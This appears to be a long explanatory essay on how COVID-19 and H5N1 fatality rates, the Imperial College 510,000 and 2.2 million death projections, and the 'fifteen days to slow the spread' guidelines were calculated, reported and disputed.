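The ratio also varied widely by place. WHO (2020) figures for 3 March show 67,217 cases and 2,834 deaths in Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began, a rate of 4.2 percent compared with about 1.2 percent in the rest of the world. Hubei accounted for nine in ten of the deaths, so the "global" rate mainly reflected one province whose hospitals had been short of intensive care and had tested mostly the seriously ill. In the same week the ratio was 9 percent in the United States, with 10 deaths among 112 confirmed cases, and 0.6 percent in South Korea,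 which was testing thousands of people at drive-through clinics. Age contributed to the gap, since several of the first Americans to die lived in one nursing home near Seattle.

### The comparison with flu

Tedros compared reported cases of COVID-19 with people "infected" by flu, so his two rates had different denominators. The usual figure for seasonal flu, about 0.1 percent, comes from models that estimate how many people fell ill, including those who were never tested. Comparing 3.4 percent with 0.1 percent would have made COVID-19 seem 34 times as deadly as flu. Christl Donnelly, who worked with the Imperial College modellers, said the next day that they put the infection fatality rate at 1 percent, which would make COVID-19 about ten times as deadly.

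The WHO had some reason to think that the number of cases was close to the number of infections. Bruce Aylward, who had led its mission to China, saw no evidence of many hidden infections. Laboratories in Guangdong province had retested 320,000 samples taken for flu surveillance and other screening, and fewer than 0.5 percent were positive. If doctors were finding nearly every infection, the case and infection fatality rates would be almost the same. Aylward allowed that antibody tests, which can detect past infections, might prove him wrong, and they later did.

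Journalists made the confusion worse. CNBC's headline, quoted in KFF's *COVID-19 Mortality Rate 3.4% Globally, WHO Says*, described the share of reported cases that had died as a global "death rate". Nebehay and Kelland kept the words "confirmed cases" in their Reuters story but compared the figure with flu's "fatality rate" without mentioning that flu's denominator was different. Even Rudan, an epidemiologist trying to clear up the misunderstanding, at one point misquoted the WHO as saying that 3.4 percent of "those infected" had died.

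### Trump's "false number"

On 4 March President Donald Trump told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that 3.4 percent was "really a false number". He called this a hunch, based on conversations with many people, and said the real rate was "way under 1%". He reasoned that people with mild cases often recover without calling a doctor.

*Why it's hard to estimate the coronavirus death rate this early* (McCarthy, 2020), a PolitiFact fact-check, concluded that the 3.4 percent figure was an early estimate that needed context, not a false one. A WHO spokeswoman told McCarthy that the ratio was "crudely calculated" and would change. Trump had correctly explained why it might be too high, but he didn't mention that some patients already counted as cases would still die.

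Scientists disagreed about how far the rate would fall. The vaccine expert Paul Offit thought Trump was right and expected the rate to drop as swine flu's had. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, said some studies suggested that 3.4 percent was about ten times too high, though others disputed this. Paul Hunter of the University of East Anglia thought 1 to 2 percent was reasonable. Anthony Fauci, the director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told Congress on the day of Trump's interview that the rate would depend on the denominator, but that "no matter how you slice it", COVID-19 was many times deadlier than flu.

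Rudan judged that Trump and the WHO were both right, each in their own way. That judgment is fair about the WHO's number and Trump's explanation, but it overrates Trump's estimate. In July 2020 the CDC's best estimate of the infection fatality rate was 0.65 percent, which is below 1 percent but several times the usual figure for flu.

### Estimates of the infection fatality rate

Verity and colleagues, most of them at Imperial, estimated an infection fatality rate of 0.66 percent for China (range 0.39 to 1.33 percent). They started with 70,117 Chinese cases and corrected for the delay between onset and death, which gave a case fatality rate of 3.67 percent. To estimate how many cases doctors had missed, they assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus and that doctors had been best at finding cases among people in their fifties, then measured the shortfall at other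 ages. After a further correction for Wuhan, where doctors had missed more cases, the rate was 1.38 percent. They then used test results from foreign residents whom governments had flown home from Wuhan, which included infections in people who would never have gone to a doctor. Counting such infections roughly halved the rate.

Health officials tested everyone on board the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, which gave a nearly complete count of infections. Of the 712 people who tested positive, ten had died by late March, or 1.4 percent, but many of the passengers were elderly. In China, Verity and colleagues estimated that 0.32 percent of cases under 60 died, compared with 6.4 percent of older ones. A country with an older population would therefore have a higher overall rate. The Imperial projection for Britain, published later in March, used 0.9 percent.

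Antibody surveys soon allowed more direct estimates of past infections. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, multiplied the share of people with antibodies in each place by its population, then divided the number of deaths by the result. The median infection fatality rate across 51 locations was 0.27 percent, or 0.23 percent after he adjusted for infections that surveys might have missed because they tested for only some types of antibody. For people under 70, the median was 0.05 percent.

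Critics thought these rates were too low. Many of the surveys used blood donors, patients or volunteers, who may differ from the general population. Ioannidis had already argued that blood donors are healthier than average and would make the rate look too high, but volunteers may come forward because they suspect they have had the disease, which would make it look too low. When a place had results from several periods, he used the result with the most infections, reasoning that antibodies fade. Some of his locations were in countries that record deaths poorly, and any missed deaths lower the rate.

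False positives are a particular problem where few people have had the virus. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 have been infected, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 1 percent of the others. A survey of the whole town would count 990 false infections along with the 1,000 real ones, cutting the estimated fatality rate by about half. Critics had raised this objection in April 2020 to a survey in Santa Clara County, California, that Ioannidis co-authored. Only 50 of its 3,330 volunteers tested positive, so even a small error rate could have produced many of the positives.

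New York City's deaths provide a check on Ioannidis's corrected median that doesn't depend on antibody tests. By the autumn of 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than a quarter of 1 percent of the city's population. Even if every New Yorker had caught the virus, the infection fatality rate there must have been higher than his median. Nobody could therefore safely apply that figure to a hard-hit city, though New York doesn't refute it as a median for 51 locations. Ioannidis himself found 0.57 percent in the places with the most deaths per person. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and Lea Merone pooled published estimates in 2020 and got an average of 0.68 percent.

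Later research explained much of the disagreement by breaking the rate down by age and country. In 2020 Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated the infection fatality rate at several ages, using surveys from places with reliable data:

| Age | Infection fatality rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% |
| 25 | 0.01% |
| 55 | 0.4% |
| 65 | 1.4% |
| 75 | 4.6% |
| 85 | 15% |

In 2022 the COVID-19 Forecasting Team published estimates in *The Lancet* of the death rate among infected people in 190 countries and territories before vaccines. The median was 0.47 percent in April 2020 and 0.31 percent by January 2021, but rates varied more than thirtyfold. In July 2020 they exceeded 1.5 percent in Japan and Spain, which have old populations. Ioannidis's median was not far below the later worldwide one, while the Imperial estimate of about 1 percent was more realistic for rich countries with many elderly people.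 But in 2023 Angelo Maria Pezzullo, Ioannidis and colleagues put the rate for people under 70 at about 0.095 percent, nearly twice Ioannidis's first estimate.

### Brown's claim that Congress was misled

Fauci's institute told a congressional committee on 11 March 2020 that COVID-19 was ten times as lethal as seasonal flu, based on a death rate of 1 percent for COVID-19 and 0.1 percent for flu. Brown (2020), in *Public Health Lessons Learned From Biases in Coronavirus Mortality Overestimation*, argues that the comparison exaggerated the danger because it mixed up two measures. The 1 percent was an adjusted case fatality rate, and the 0.1 percent was an infection fatality rate.

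Brown is right that officials used the terms loosely. An editorial Fauci co-wrote in February called flu's 0.1 percent a case fatality rate, although it wasn't the death rate among diagnosed patients. But Brown's own account of the testimony weakens his main charge. The committee heard that the rate for COVID-19 was 2 to 3 percent, and that officials had lowered it to 1 percent to include infected people with mild symptoms or none. The 1 percent figure was therefore a rough infection fatality rate, and it matched Donnelly's estimate from a week earlier.

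The flu figure is another problem for Brown's argument. The CDC's estimates divide flu deaths by the number of people who fell ill, so they leave out infections without symptoms. Including those infections would lower flu's death rate and widen the gap with COVID-19. If the CDC's 0.65 percent is right, ten times was still somewhat too high, but Brown's argument depends on a much larger error.

Brown also cites the death toll. About 80,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by 9 May 2020, the same number officials had given for the severe 2017–18 flu season, and he thought it clear that COVID-19 deaths that season would come nowhere near 800,000. But the toll also depends on how many people catch the virus, and most Americans had not caught it by May, partly because they were avoiding one another. The official toll passed 800,000 in December 2021, though by then the virus had been spreading for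 almost two years.

### H5N1 in 2026

The case fatality rate of H5N1 bird flu is much higher, and its denominator is just as uncertain. Between January 2003 and 7 October 2026, countries reported 1,005 human cases and 479 deaths, or 47.6 percent, according to WHO figures in Avian Flu Diary's *WHO* (2026). The rate has changed greatly over time, as the totals in WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) show:

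| Period | Cases | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | 468 | 282 | 60% |
| 2010–2014 | 233 | 125 | 54% |
| 2015–2019 | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| 2020–2024 | 102 | 10 | 10% |
| 2025 | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The low rate for 2020 to 2024 comes largely from the United States, which reported 68 of the 102 cases but only one of the deaths. Nine of the other 34 cases, or 26 percent, were fatal.

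American health officials have been testing people who work with infected cattle and poultry, so they find many mild infections. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) reproduces figures from the European Union's disease-control agency, which counted 76 US cases of H5 bird flu between April 2024 and 27 November 2026. Three of these people, about 4 percent, died. Washington State Department of Health's *Bird Flu Current Situation and Data* records one of the infections, in 2025, as H5N5 rather than the related strain H5N1.

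Five of the American cases came in October and November 2026. Three were dairy workers with eye irritation who did not need hospital treatment. Another dairy worker, who had underlying health conditions, died on 1 November. This was the first reported death anywhere after exposure to infected dairy cattle. Oregon had released no details of the fifth case.

Testing alone may not explain the difference between 4 and 48 percent. CDC's *Global Summary of Human Cases of H5N1 Bird Flu* (2026) notes that most infections abroad involve a different genetic group of the virus, which may be more dangerous. But doctors are also missing mild cases. In 2024 the CDC found antibodies in 8 of 115 workers from infected American dairy farms, and only four of them remembered being ill. In November 2026 Chinese border officials found H5N1 in a man arriving from Vietnam with a cough and a runny nose. Two days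 later he had no cough or fever, and without the border check he would probably never have been counted.

Neither percentage is an infection fatality rate, and neither can predict how deadly H5N1 would be in a pandemic, because the virus would have to change before it could spread easily among people. Henry Niman's 2004 forecast of a billion deaths depended on ignoring both problems. The WHO still considers the risk to the general population low, since the virus rarely infects people.

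## The Imperial College projection of 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and 30 colleagues at Imperial College London published a study, usually called Report 9, of how governments could slow COVID-19 without a vaccine. They calculated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals responded to the virus. The official summary (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) contains neither number and focuses on the choice between two policies, both of which would prevent many of those deaths.

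### How the model produced 510,000

Imperial's program, later named CovidSim, is an individual-based model that the team adapted from one for pandemic flu. It simulates a population that resembles the real one, in which each person has an age, a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. Infected people can pass the virus to those they live, study or work with, or to others in the area. Their chances of falling ill, going to hospital or dying depend on their age. Modellers then change people's contacts to represent a policy and run the program again. Because who infects whom depends partly on chance, they usually average several runs.

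Ferguson explains in his evidence to Britain's Covid inquiry (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023) that this detail lets modellers represent measures such as household quarantine directly. A simpler compartmental model only counts how many people are susceptible, infectious or recovered, so it has to treat most measures as a general cut in contacts.

One of the main inputs was the number of people each case infects at the start, when nobody is immune. The team used 2.4, based on the early spread in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. As people recover and become immune, each case infects fewer others. The number falls to one when the immune share reaches

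1 − 1/2.4 = 0.58, or 58 percent.

After that the epidemic shrinks, but people who are already infectious keep spreading the virus, so the final share is higher. In the simplest epidemic model, where everybody mixes at random, the share z who eventually catch the virus satisfies z = 1 − e^(−2.4z), so z is about 88 percent. CovidSim gave 81 percent, probably because its simulated people repeatedly meet the same relatives and colleagues, many of whom have already had the virus.

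The other main input was an infection fatality rate of 0.9 percent. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so

65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths.

This is 7 percent below the published 510,000. For the United States, with about 330 million people, the same calculation gives 2.4 million, 9 percent above the published 2.2 million. The calculation is approximate because 0.9 percent is a rounded average and the risk of death rises steeply with age. The published totals imply rates of about 0.97 percent for Great Britain and 0.82 percent for the younger American population.

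The fatality rate was also uncertain. CEBM's *UK assessments*, a summary from an Oxford research centre, gives its range as 0.4 to 1.4 percent. Ferguson notes that projected deaths are proportional to this rate, so the range for Great Britain would be about 230,000 to 790,000. He concedes that the team could have made this explicit in the report.

The team called the scenario unlikely, in a sentence that begins, "In the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". But the same passage says "we would predict" 510,000 deaths, which sounds like a forecast to anyone who misses the opening. CEBM's summary kept "in the absence of control measures" but dropped "unlikely" and the condition about behaviour.

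### Mitigation and suppression

The report compared two kinds of response. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, so that hospitals see fewer patients at once and the population gradually becomes immune. Suppression cuts contacts until each case infects fewer than one other person, and keeps cases low until a vaccine arrives. The results for Great Britain over two years, with each case initially infecting 2.4 others, were:

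| Response | Deaths |
|---|---|
| None, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing by everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing by everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 |
| Suppression: all four of these measures | 8,700–39,000 |

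For the United States, projected deaths under mitigation were 1.1 to 1.2 million. The ranges for suppression show the effect of timing. Deaths were lowest when the government closed schools and ordered distancing once 60 new COVID-19 patients entered intensive care in a week, and usually highest when it waited for 400. It relaxed these two measures when weekly admissions fell to a quarter of the level that had triggered them, and brought them back when admissions rose again. In many of the simulations, the measures were in force for most of the two years.

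For the mitigation figure, the team assumed that people over 70 could cut their contacts by 75 percent while others lived much as usual. Ferguson thought this optimistic, but kept it to show that hospitals would be overwhelmed even so. Peak demand for intensive care would have been about eight times what the country could provide.

Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* reported that 2.2 million Americans could die "if extreme action isn't taken". This wording merged the scenarios of no action and moderate action, although Imperial College's projection for moderate action was about half as high.

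### What changed in London

On the day the report was published, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked everyone to stop non-essential contact and travel. Mahase wrote in *Covid-19*, a BMJ news story, that the modelling had forced the government to change its plan. According to Axios, the BBC called the report the "crucial piece of evidence".

Ministers' advisers had seen much of the modelling earlier. On 3 March SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, discussed mitigation calculations from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. A summary paper warned that in the reasonable worst case, demand for beds would still greatly exceed supply. On 10 March Ferguson asked Downing Street officials whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

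SAGE's minutes for 13 March still recorded unanimous agreement that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak, along with a warning that the measures then planned might not reduce demand enough for the health service to cope. Ferguson says he asked the service's representatives at that meeting whether it could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and got a very clear "No". The next day he sent slides comparing mitigation with suppression, which he believes senior ministers saw on 15 March. By his account, the government had in effect made its decision the day before the report came out.

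The report therefore explained and publicised a change of policy more than it started one, although Imperial's earlier calculations had contributed to that change. The new information in mid-March was mainly about hospitals. Doctors in Britain and Italy had found that the need for intensive care was nearly twice what modellers had expected, and the first hospital data suggested that Britain's epidemic was further advanced than anyone had thought. BuzzFeed reported that Azra Ghani, one of the Imperial team, told journalists on 16 March, "We were expecting herd immunity to build", and said they now realised the country could not cope with that.

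Officials may have been slow to accept the likely death toll because it was labelled a "reasonable worst case". In early March 2020, SAGE included in that worst case Imperial's estimate that about 1 percent of infected people would die, and advised that the real rate would probably be lower. Ferguson considered 1 percent a likely value. *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) suggests that the label may have contributed to the government's gradual approach. Officials treated what Ferguson regarded as a realistic estimate as an unlikely worst case, whereas during swine flu the public had mistaken a worst case for a forecast.

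The report also concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", but did not state the condition this depended on. Ferguson later explained that "viable" referred to the government's aim of keeping demand within the health service's capacity. The team had warned that the social and economic effects of suppression would be profound, but had not weighed them against the deaths. A reader with a different aim could therefore accept all the report's numbers and still reject its conclusion.

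The report also did not model the lockdown that Johnson announced on 23 March. Ferguson compares its strictest package to the measures of 16 to 20 March, which included closing schools. The inquiry later used his team's modelling to estimate that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. Johnston (2026) quotes critics of this figure in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

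### What changed in Washington

The White House's coronavirus task force had received Imperial's projections about a week before publication, according to a *New York Times* report that Axios cited. On 16 March the task force advised Americans to avoid gatherings of ten or more people, restaurants and unnecessary travel. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the task force, cited the British analysis that day. According to The Independent's *Coronavirus*, she said her team had focused especially on its finding that a whole household should quarantine for 14 days if one member fell ill. That finding came from the policy scenarios, not from the projection of 2.2 million deaths.

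The American response was already under way. President Trump had declared a national emergency on 13 March, and several states had ordered their schools to close. The 2.2 million figure probably had more influence at the end of March. *2.2 Million American Deaths from Covid-19?*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cites news reports that advisers told Trump about the figure and that it helped persuade him to extend the federal guidelines through April.

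Trump then suggested that a toll far below 2.2 million would show that his policies had succeeded. This comparison would make almost any policy look successful, and it would credit the government with every life saved by people who stayed home voluntarily.

### The "revision" from 500,000 to 20,000

On 25 March Ferguson told a committee of MPs that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower, as Truth or Fiction (2020) reported. People on social media claimed that he had cut his prediction from 500,000, thereby admitting that the first figure was wrong.

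Ferguson's lower figure did not replace his earlier one, because the two were for different policies. National Review, a conservative magazine, pointed out that the study's 500,000 deaths were for a country that carried on as before, and that the study also included totals below 20,000 for repeated lockdowns. Britain had since adopted strict measures. Ferguson had already given similar numbers when the report appeared. Mahase quotes him as expecting "maybe tens of thousands of deaths", or perhaps only a few thousand, under the new policy. The Washington Times (2020) reported that he stood by the 500,000 figure for a country that took no steps against the virus.

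By then, data from Europe suggested that the virus was spreading faster than the team had assumed, so one input had changed in the opposite direction from the one his critics supposed. Faster spread makes an uncontrolled epidemic slightly worse and suppression harder.

But the figure of 20,000, which critics used to accuse Ferguson of exaggerating, was a forecast, and it was far too low. Hospital deaths in Britain passed that number on 25 April, and by early July death certificates had recorded about 55,000 deaths. The report itself gave reason to doubt the forecast. It projected 39,000 deaths if all four measures began when weekly admissions to intensive care reached 400, the latest starting point in the simulations. Ferguson acknowledges that admissions had already passed 400 by 22 March. The lockdown was stricter than the simulated measures, which may explain his optimism.

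The claim soon joined a longer list of Ferguson's supposed failures, which The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) examined. Some entries had a real source but were quoted without their conditions or range. The figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths was a planning assumption. In 2002 his team had estimated that between 50 and 50,000 people would die of the human form of mad cow disease, and critics usually quote only the upper end. The actual toll since 1995 was 178. He had also told The Guardian in 2005 that scaling up the 1918 flu to the modern population would "probably" give around 200 million deaths, with little indication that this rough comparison depended on a similar virus. The Ferret could not find a source for a fourth entry, 150,000 human deaths from foot-and-mouth disease.

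### The code and the attempts to check it

Imperial did not release its code with the report. Ferguson said the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented", a remark quoted in *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020). That paper called the delay understandable in an emergency, but argued that modellers who adapt a flu model to a new disease need to show that it suits its new purpose.

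The team published a tidied version of the code about a month later, with help from engineers at GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing company. Some programmers called it badly written and poorly tested, and found that it could give different results even with the same settings and the same starting point for its random numbers. Runs of a random model normally differ, but runs with the same settings and starting point should match exactly. When they don't, errors are harder to find.

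A check led by the University of Cambridge nevertheless reproduced the report's results from files released in *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, 2020). This showed that the released program produced the published numbers, but it did not test the assumptions. A programming error could hardly explain the 510,000, since multiplying three numbers gives nearly the same answer. The suppression results depend much more on the details of the program.

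Other models offer a more independent test. Ferguson says the London School's compartmental model gave very similar results. The published version, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020), projected 350,000 deaths in an uncontrolled British epidemic, with a range of 170,000 to 480,000. The scale of the danger is similar, but the central figure is almost a third lower than Imperial's 510,000, which lies just outside the range.

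Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran CovidSim with the information available in March, using about 70 million simulated people. Their BMJ paper, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), confirmed Imperial's main results. It found that no mitigation strategy would have kept British deaths below 200,000 without a vaccine, and that adding school closures to some packages of measures would reduce the first peak but increase total deaths. Closing schools protects many young people from infection at first, so more of them can spread the virus in a later wave, after restrictions on older people have ended.

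Graeme Ackland, one of the Edinburgh researchers, concluded that the Imperial model had proved "remarkably accurate", according to Scheuber and van Elsland in Imperial's own account of the study. But Rice and colleagues found that the model would have forecast the first wave well only if it had assumed that each case initially infected about 3.5 people, well above the highest value in Report 9, so its structure held up better than its inputs. An outside scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that people would take the finding about closures out of context and apply it to the second wave, when universities appeared to be hot spots of infection.

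In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues published a study of CovidSim's sensitivity in *Nature Computational Science*. They identified the 19 of the program's 940 adjustable inputs that affected the results most. The results could be up to three times as uncertain as these inputs. If the inputs were typically uncertain by 10 percent, the projected deaths could be uncertain by about 30 percent. Report 9 varied only a few inputs. Ferguson attributes this to a lack of time and the computing power each run required, and says he would otherwise have explored more assumptions about how well distancing and quarantine worked.

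### Projected and recorded deaths

Two years after the report, death certificates had recorded about 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom, and the United States had reported about 970,000. Both tolls are less than half the number projected without any response. This does not mean the projections were too high, because governments and individuals did respond, and vaccines arrived within a year. New variants were also more dangerous than the virus in the model.

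The projections that assumed government action are somewhat fairer to compare with the actual death tolls. The American toll came close to the 1.1 to 1.2 million that Imperial had projected for mitigation, although Americans had vaccines and many states used stricter measures for a time. The British toll was almost five times the highest projection for all four suppression measures, but Britain introduced measures later than in any of the simulations and reimposed them less promptly than the simulations assumed. Imperial overestimated the peak demand for intensive care, partly because patients spent less time there than it had assumed and many people died at home or in care homes.

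### Whether "no response" was ever realistic

The most serious criticism is that people would have avoided crowds, washed their hands and kept their children at home whatever the government did. The Volokh Conspiracy calls it "entirely fanciful" to suppose that they would carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands died around them. The Spectator Australia called 510,000 a "fantasy scare number" for the same reason. If these critics are right, the word "unlikely" was too weak, and journalists who described 2.2 million as a realistic worst case misled their readers. The Volokh Conspiracy also faults Ferguson for not correcting those journalists and for comparing the danger with the 1918 flu, which killed a similar share of Americans.

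The objection affects the case for policy as well as the headline. Anyone who measures a lockdown's benefit against a baseline of 510,000 deaths credits the lockdown with lives that voluntary caution would have saved anyway.

Ferguson replies that epidemiologists routinely include a scenario without intervention as a baseline for measuring the benefits of intervening. His team left out voluntary changes in behaviour because nobody had a tested model of them. Flu planners had done the same, and a paper in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) notes that earlier studies assumed no widespread changes in behaviour beyond the measures they examined. Ferguson adds that 510,000 may have been too low for a country that did nothing, because his team assumed that patients would still receive hospital treatment. "Worst case" was therefore a poor name for the figure, which combined an extreme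 assumption about behaviour with a moderate one about the virus and an optimistic one about hospitals.

His colleague Steven Riley had tried to include voluntary caution in a paper that SAGE's modelling group considered on 11 March. Riley supposed that people would cut their contacts once hospitals were full. This would slow the epidemic but stretch it to as much as 18 months, during which 400,000 to 1.7 million people would die, because many patients would go untreated. The argument for acting sooner, given in another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), is that if people are going to reduce their contacts anyway, waiting until intensive care is full means that far more of them die first. So adding behaviour to a model does not necessarily lower the projected death toll. But Riley's result depended on a four- to fivefold rise in the fatality rate, an assumption Ferguson found hard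 to defend.

Later experience gives some support to each side. Sweden relied more on voluntary measures than most of Europe, and Ferguson accepts that Swedes reduced their contacts enough to make the first wave shrink. Fewer than 10 percent of them had immunity afterwards, far below the 81 percent in Report 9's projection. In Bulgaria, where the government had lifted most restrictions by the autumn of 2020, a wave that November and December killed 0.25 percent of the population, and another the following spring killed 0.2 percent. Although Bulgarians knew about the danger and could avoid one another, the two waves killed about 0.45 percent of the population in five months, more than half the 0.78 percent that Report 9 had projected for Great Britain if nobody reacted.

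## "Fifteen days to slow the spread" and other dated pandemic promises

On 16 March 2020, the White House asked Americans to change their habits for 15 days. The same day, Imperial College published simulations in which restrictions lasted for most of two years. Before the 15 days were over, the White House added another month. Critics of the pandemic response now cite "fifteen days to slow the spread" as an example of official dishonesty.

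People judge an end date for restrictions differently from a projection of deaths. A death toll depends partly on the virus, and everyone is glad if it turns out lower than projected. But a government decides when to lift its restrictions, so people hear an end date as a promise. If the date passes and the restrictions stay, the government seems to have broken its word, even if it had good reasons. Officials may have meant only that they would review the restrictions on that date, but this condition is easily lost.

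### The American guidelines

The White House's *15 Days to Slow the Spread* guidelines were advisory. They told sick people to stay at home, along with the whole household of anyone who tested positive, and told older people to keep away from others. President Trump said he was not considering a nationwide lockdown at that point. State governors issued the stay-at-home orders, sometimes with no end date. Californians were under lockdown "until further notice", as a paper from Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics noted that month.

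At the launch, officials gave reporters three different impressions of how long the disruption would last, according to the White House transcript. Trump said people were talking about July or August, and that it could be longer. Anthony Fauci then said the outbreak might last until summer, but the measures were "a 15-day trial guideline" that officials would reconsider. Deborah Birx, the task force's coordinator, said that if everybody complied for 15 days there would be "a dramatic difference", and nobody would have to worry about ventilators or intensive care beds. A careful listener could have worked out that the 15 days were a trial period, but the title of the guidelines did not mention a trial.

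Fifteen days was barely long enough for a trial. In Heritage Foundation's *The Wisdom of Trump's 15 Days to Slow Spread of COVID-19*, the conservative think tank defended the period with data on incubation. Half of the people who develop symptoms do so within about five days of infection, and nearly all within twelve, so any improvement in the figures would lag the measures by one to two weeks. Deaths lag by much more. Patients who died did so about 18 days after their first symptoms, on average, which puts a typical death

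5 + 18 = 23 days

after infection. When the 15 days ended, most of the people dying would still be people who had caught the virus before the guidelines began.

Trump had hoped to reopen the country by Easter, 12 April. On 29 March he extended the guidelines to 30 April and called Easter "just an aspiration" (White House, 2020). He said modelling showed that deaths would peak in two weeks. Birx told reporters that her team had reviewed 12 models and then made its own estimates from reported cases. The models projected 1.6 to 2.2 million deaths if no countermeasures were taken. Trump also predicted that by 1 June the country would be "well on our way to recovery".

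The federal guidelines expired on 30 April, after about 45 days, and Trump did not renew them. Later restrictions came mostly from states and cities. People who complain that 15 days turned into a year or more are therefore judging the White House's timeline by restrictions that were mostly imposed by other governments.

### Flattening the curve

The curve is a graph of how many people are infected at any one time. Slower spread makes it lower and longer, so fewer patients need a hospital bed at once. British ministers had the same aim, and Boris Johnson said in his *PM statement on coronavirus* of 16 March 2020 that the objective was to "delay and flatten the peak".

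Slower spread lowers the peak much more than it lowers the total number of infections. In the simplest epidemic model, if each case initially infects R others, the largest share of the population that is infectious at once is

1 − (1 + ln R) / R.

Imperial's main value for R was 2.4. If people cut their contacts by a quarter and keep this up throughout the epidemic, R falls to 1.8:

| | R = 2.4 | R = 1.8 |
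|---|---|---|
| Largest share infectious at once | 22% | 12% |
| Share infected by the end | 88% | 73% |

The peak falls by almost half, but the total falls by only about a sixth. If people return to normal before 58 percent of them are immune, the virus can spread again. A flatter curve can still save many lives, because hospitals can treat more of the sick and some people will avoid infection until a vaccine arrives.

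A short pause mainly delays an epidemic. Suppose a country has 100,000 infectious people, halves that number in 15 days and then lifts every restriction. If infections again double every five days, the number is back to 100,000 on day 20. The country has gained 20 days to make tests and masks, but nearly everyone can still catch the virus. Arkansas, for example, had relatively few cases in the spring of 2020, and its surge began in May, after the federal guidelines had expired.

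The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's *COVID-19 Lockdown* (2020) summarises a modelling study in which lockdowns shorter than 15 days did almost nothing to relieve hospitals, and extending them beyond 45 days brought diminishing benefits. Shen and Bar-Yam's *Why A 5-Week Lockdown Can Stop COVID-19* (2020) argued that five weeks could be enough, with people staying at home except for essentials and no travel between cities. The White House asked for much looser restrictions, for less than half as long.

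"Slow the spread" therefore accurately described what the guidelines could do, but Birx's assurance about ventilators and intensive care beds did not, because the 15 days could at best postpone the need for them.

### Birx's account

In her 2022 memoir, *Silent Invasion*, Birx writes that as soon as she and her colleagues had persuaded the Trump administration to adopt a two-week shutdown, she was trying to work out how to extend it. The 15 days were a start, but "I knew it would be just that". She did not yet have the numbers to make the case for a longer period, "but I had two weeks to get them". The economist David Henderson quotes the passage, from a chapter called "Turning Fifteen into Thirty", in his review of the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

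Henderson concludes from this that Birx planned a much longer lockdown from the beginning, and that she knew what she wanted to find before she looked for the data. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, went further and presented the passage as an admission of deceit. It also quoted her describing the ten-person limit on gatherings as part of a "spoonful-of-sugar approach". She wanted to end gatherings between households entirely, and the limit was a first step.

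The passage shows that Birx expected an extension when she spoke to reporters only about what 15 days would achieve. She did not correct the impression that 15 days might be enough, although Fauci partly did. The passage is weaker evidence that the extension was unjustified. Birx wrote that she lacked the numbers to make her case, but she did not write that there was no reason to expect a long epidemic, and Imperial had just published such a reason.

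Still, someone looking for numbers to support a decision may not question them enough. On 18 March, Birx consulted foreign experts, who estimated 150,000 to 500,000 American deaths over the next few months even if everybody obeyed a strict lockdown. Henderson points out that the country had not quite reached 150,000 deaths by the end of July, with much looser compliance. If so, the estimates for a strict lockdown were too pessimistic.

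### How the slogan became a charge

Henderson later recalled in his review that the government told Americans to "lock down for 15 days to 'flatten the curve'". His version of the slogan turns federal advice into a lockdown and combines the White House's 15 days with the epidemiologists' curve. In March 2020 he had believed the period would be short, while some people around him suspected that officials meant to ask for more time. Birx's book convinced him that the suspicion was right.

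The length of the restrictions was also a theme of the congressional investigation. *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, concludes that "unscientific" lockdowns did more harm than good. Four of its findings are about the damage "enduring" lockdowns did to the economy, mental health, physical health and the development of young people. The subcommittee's chairman, Brad Wenstrup, wrote that restrictions on freedoms "sow distrust in public health".

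Republicans led that committee (Dillinger, 2024, *House COVID-19 panel releases final report criticizing public health response*). But a Republican president had extended the 15 days, and his party had once praised him for it. In July 2020 Steve Scalise, a senior House Republican, told a hearing that the extra 30 days could save one or two million lives and that Trump "did save those lives", according to CNN's *Fauci, Top Health Experts Testify on U.S. Virus Response* (2020). Scalise was crediting the extension with preventing nearly all the deaths projected for an epidemic with no response.

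The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue more broadly in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that experts had doubted the value of such restrictions before the pandemic, and that officials then adopted them with more confidence than the evidence allowed and too little tolerance for dissent. On this view, the missed date matters mainly as a sign that officials were not open with the public about what they knew and intended.

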